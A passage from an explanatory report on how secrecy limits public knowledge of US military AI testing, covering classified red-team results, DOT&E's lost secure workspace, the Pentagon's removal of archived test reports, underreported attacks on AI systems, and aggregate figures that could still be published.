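### What classification hides

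Classification keeps the most useful figures from the public. SABER's work is classified Secret, some of the programmes that DOT&E oversees are classified, and the NSA has published no results from its tests of Mythos. The unpublished results could include dozens of successful repairs or serious weaknesses, so their absence isn't evidence for either.

Secrecy also limits testing capacity. GAO found that DOT&E had lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder for staff to oversee tests that involve classified information. Hiring more testers would not entirely solve this problem if they lacked secure space to read the data.

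The Pentagon has removed 25 years of DOT&E's annual reports from public view. It argued that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. The concern is reasonable because a model can sort through thousands of pages that no analyst would have time to read, but foreign governments have had years to download the reports. POGO, a watchdog group that has republished them, found that on 17 August the files were still on the same website and only the links had been removed. Anyone with an old web address, including an adversary, could still open the files, though Americans looking for them might conclude that they no longer existed.

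Several workshop participants thought that companies might also prefer not to look for weaknesses in AI, because these attract so much attention. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs a public collection of attacks on AI. In September 2022 it held 15 cases, which Musser and his colleagues called a probable "severe undercount". Only one case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, resembled a standard type of attack carried out outside a research setting.

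The Pentagon could still publish totals that don't identify particular systems, such as the number of AI-enabled systems in service, the share that an independent red team has attacked, and the median time from finding a weakness to fixing it in every copy.
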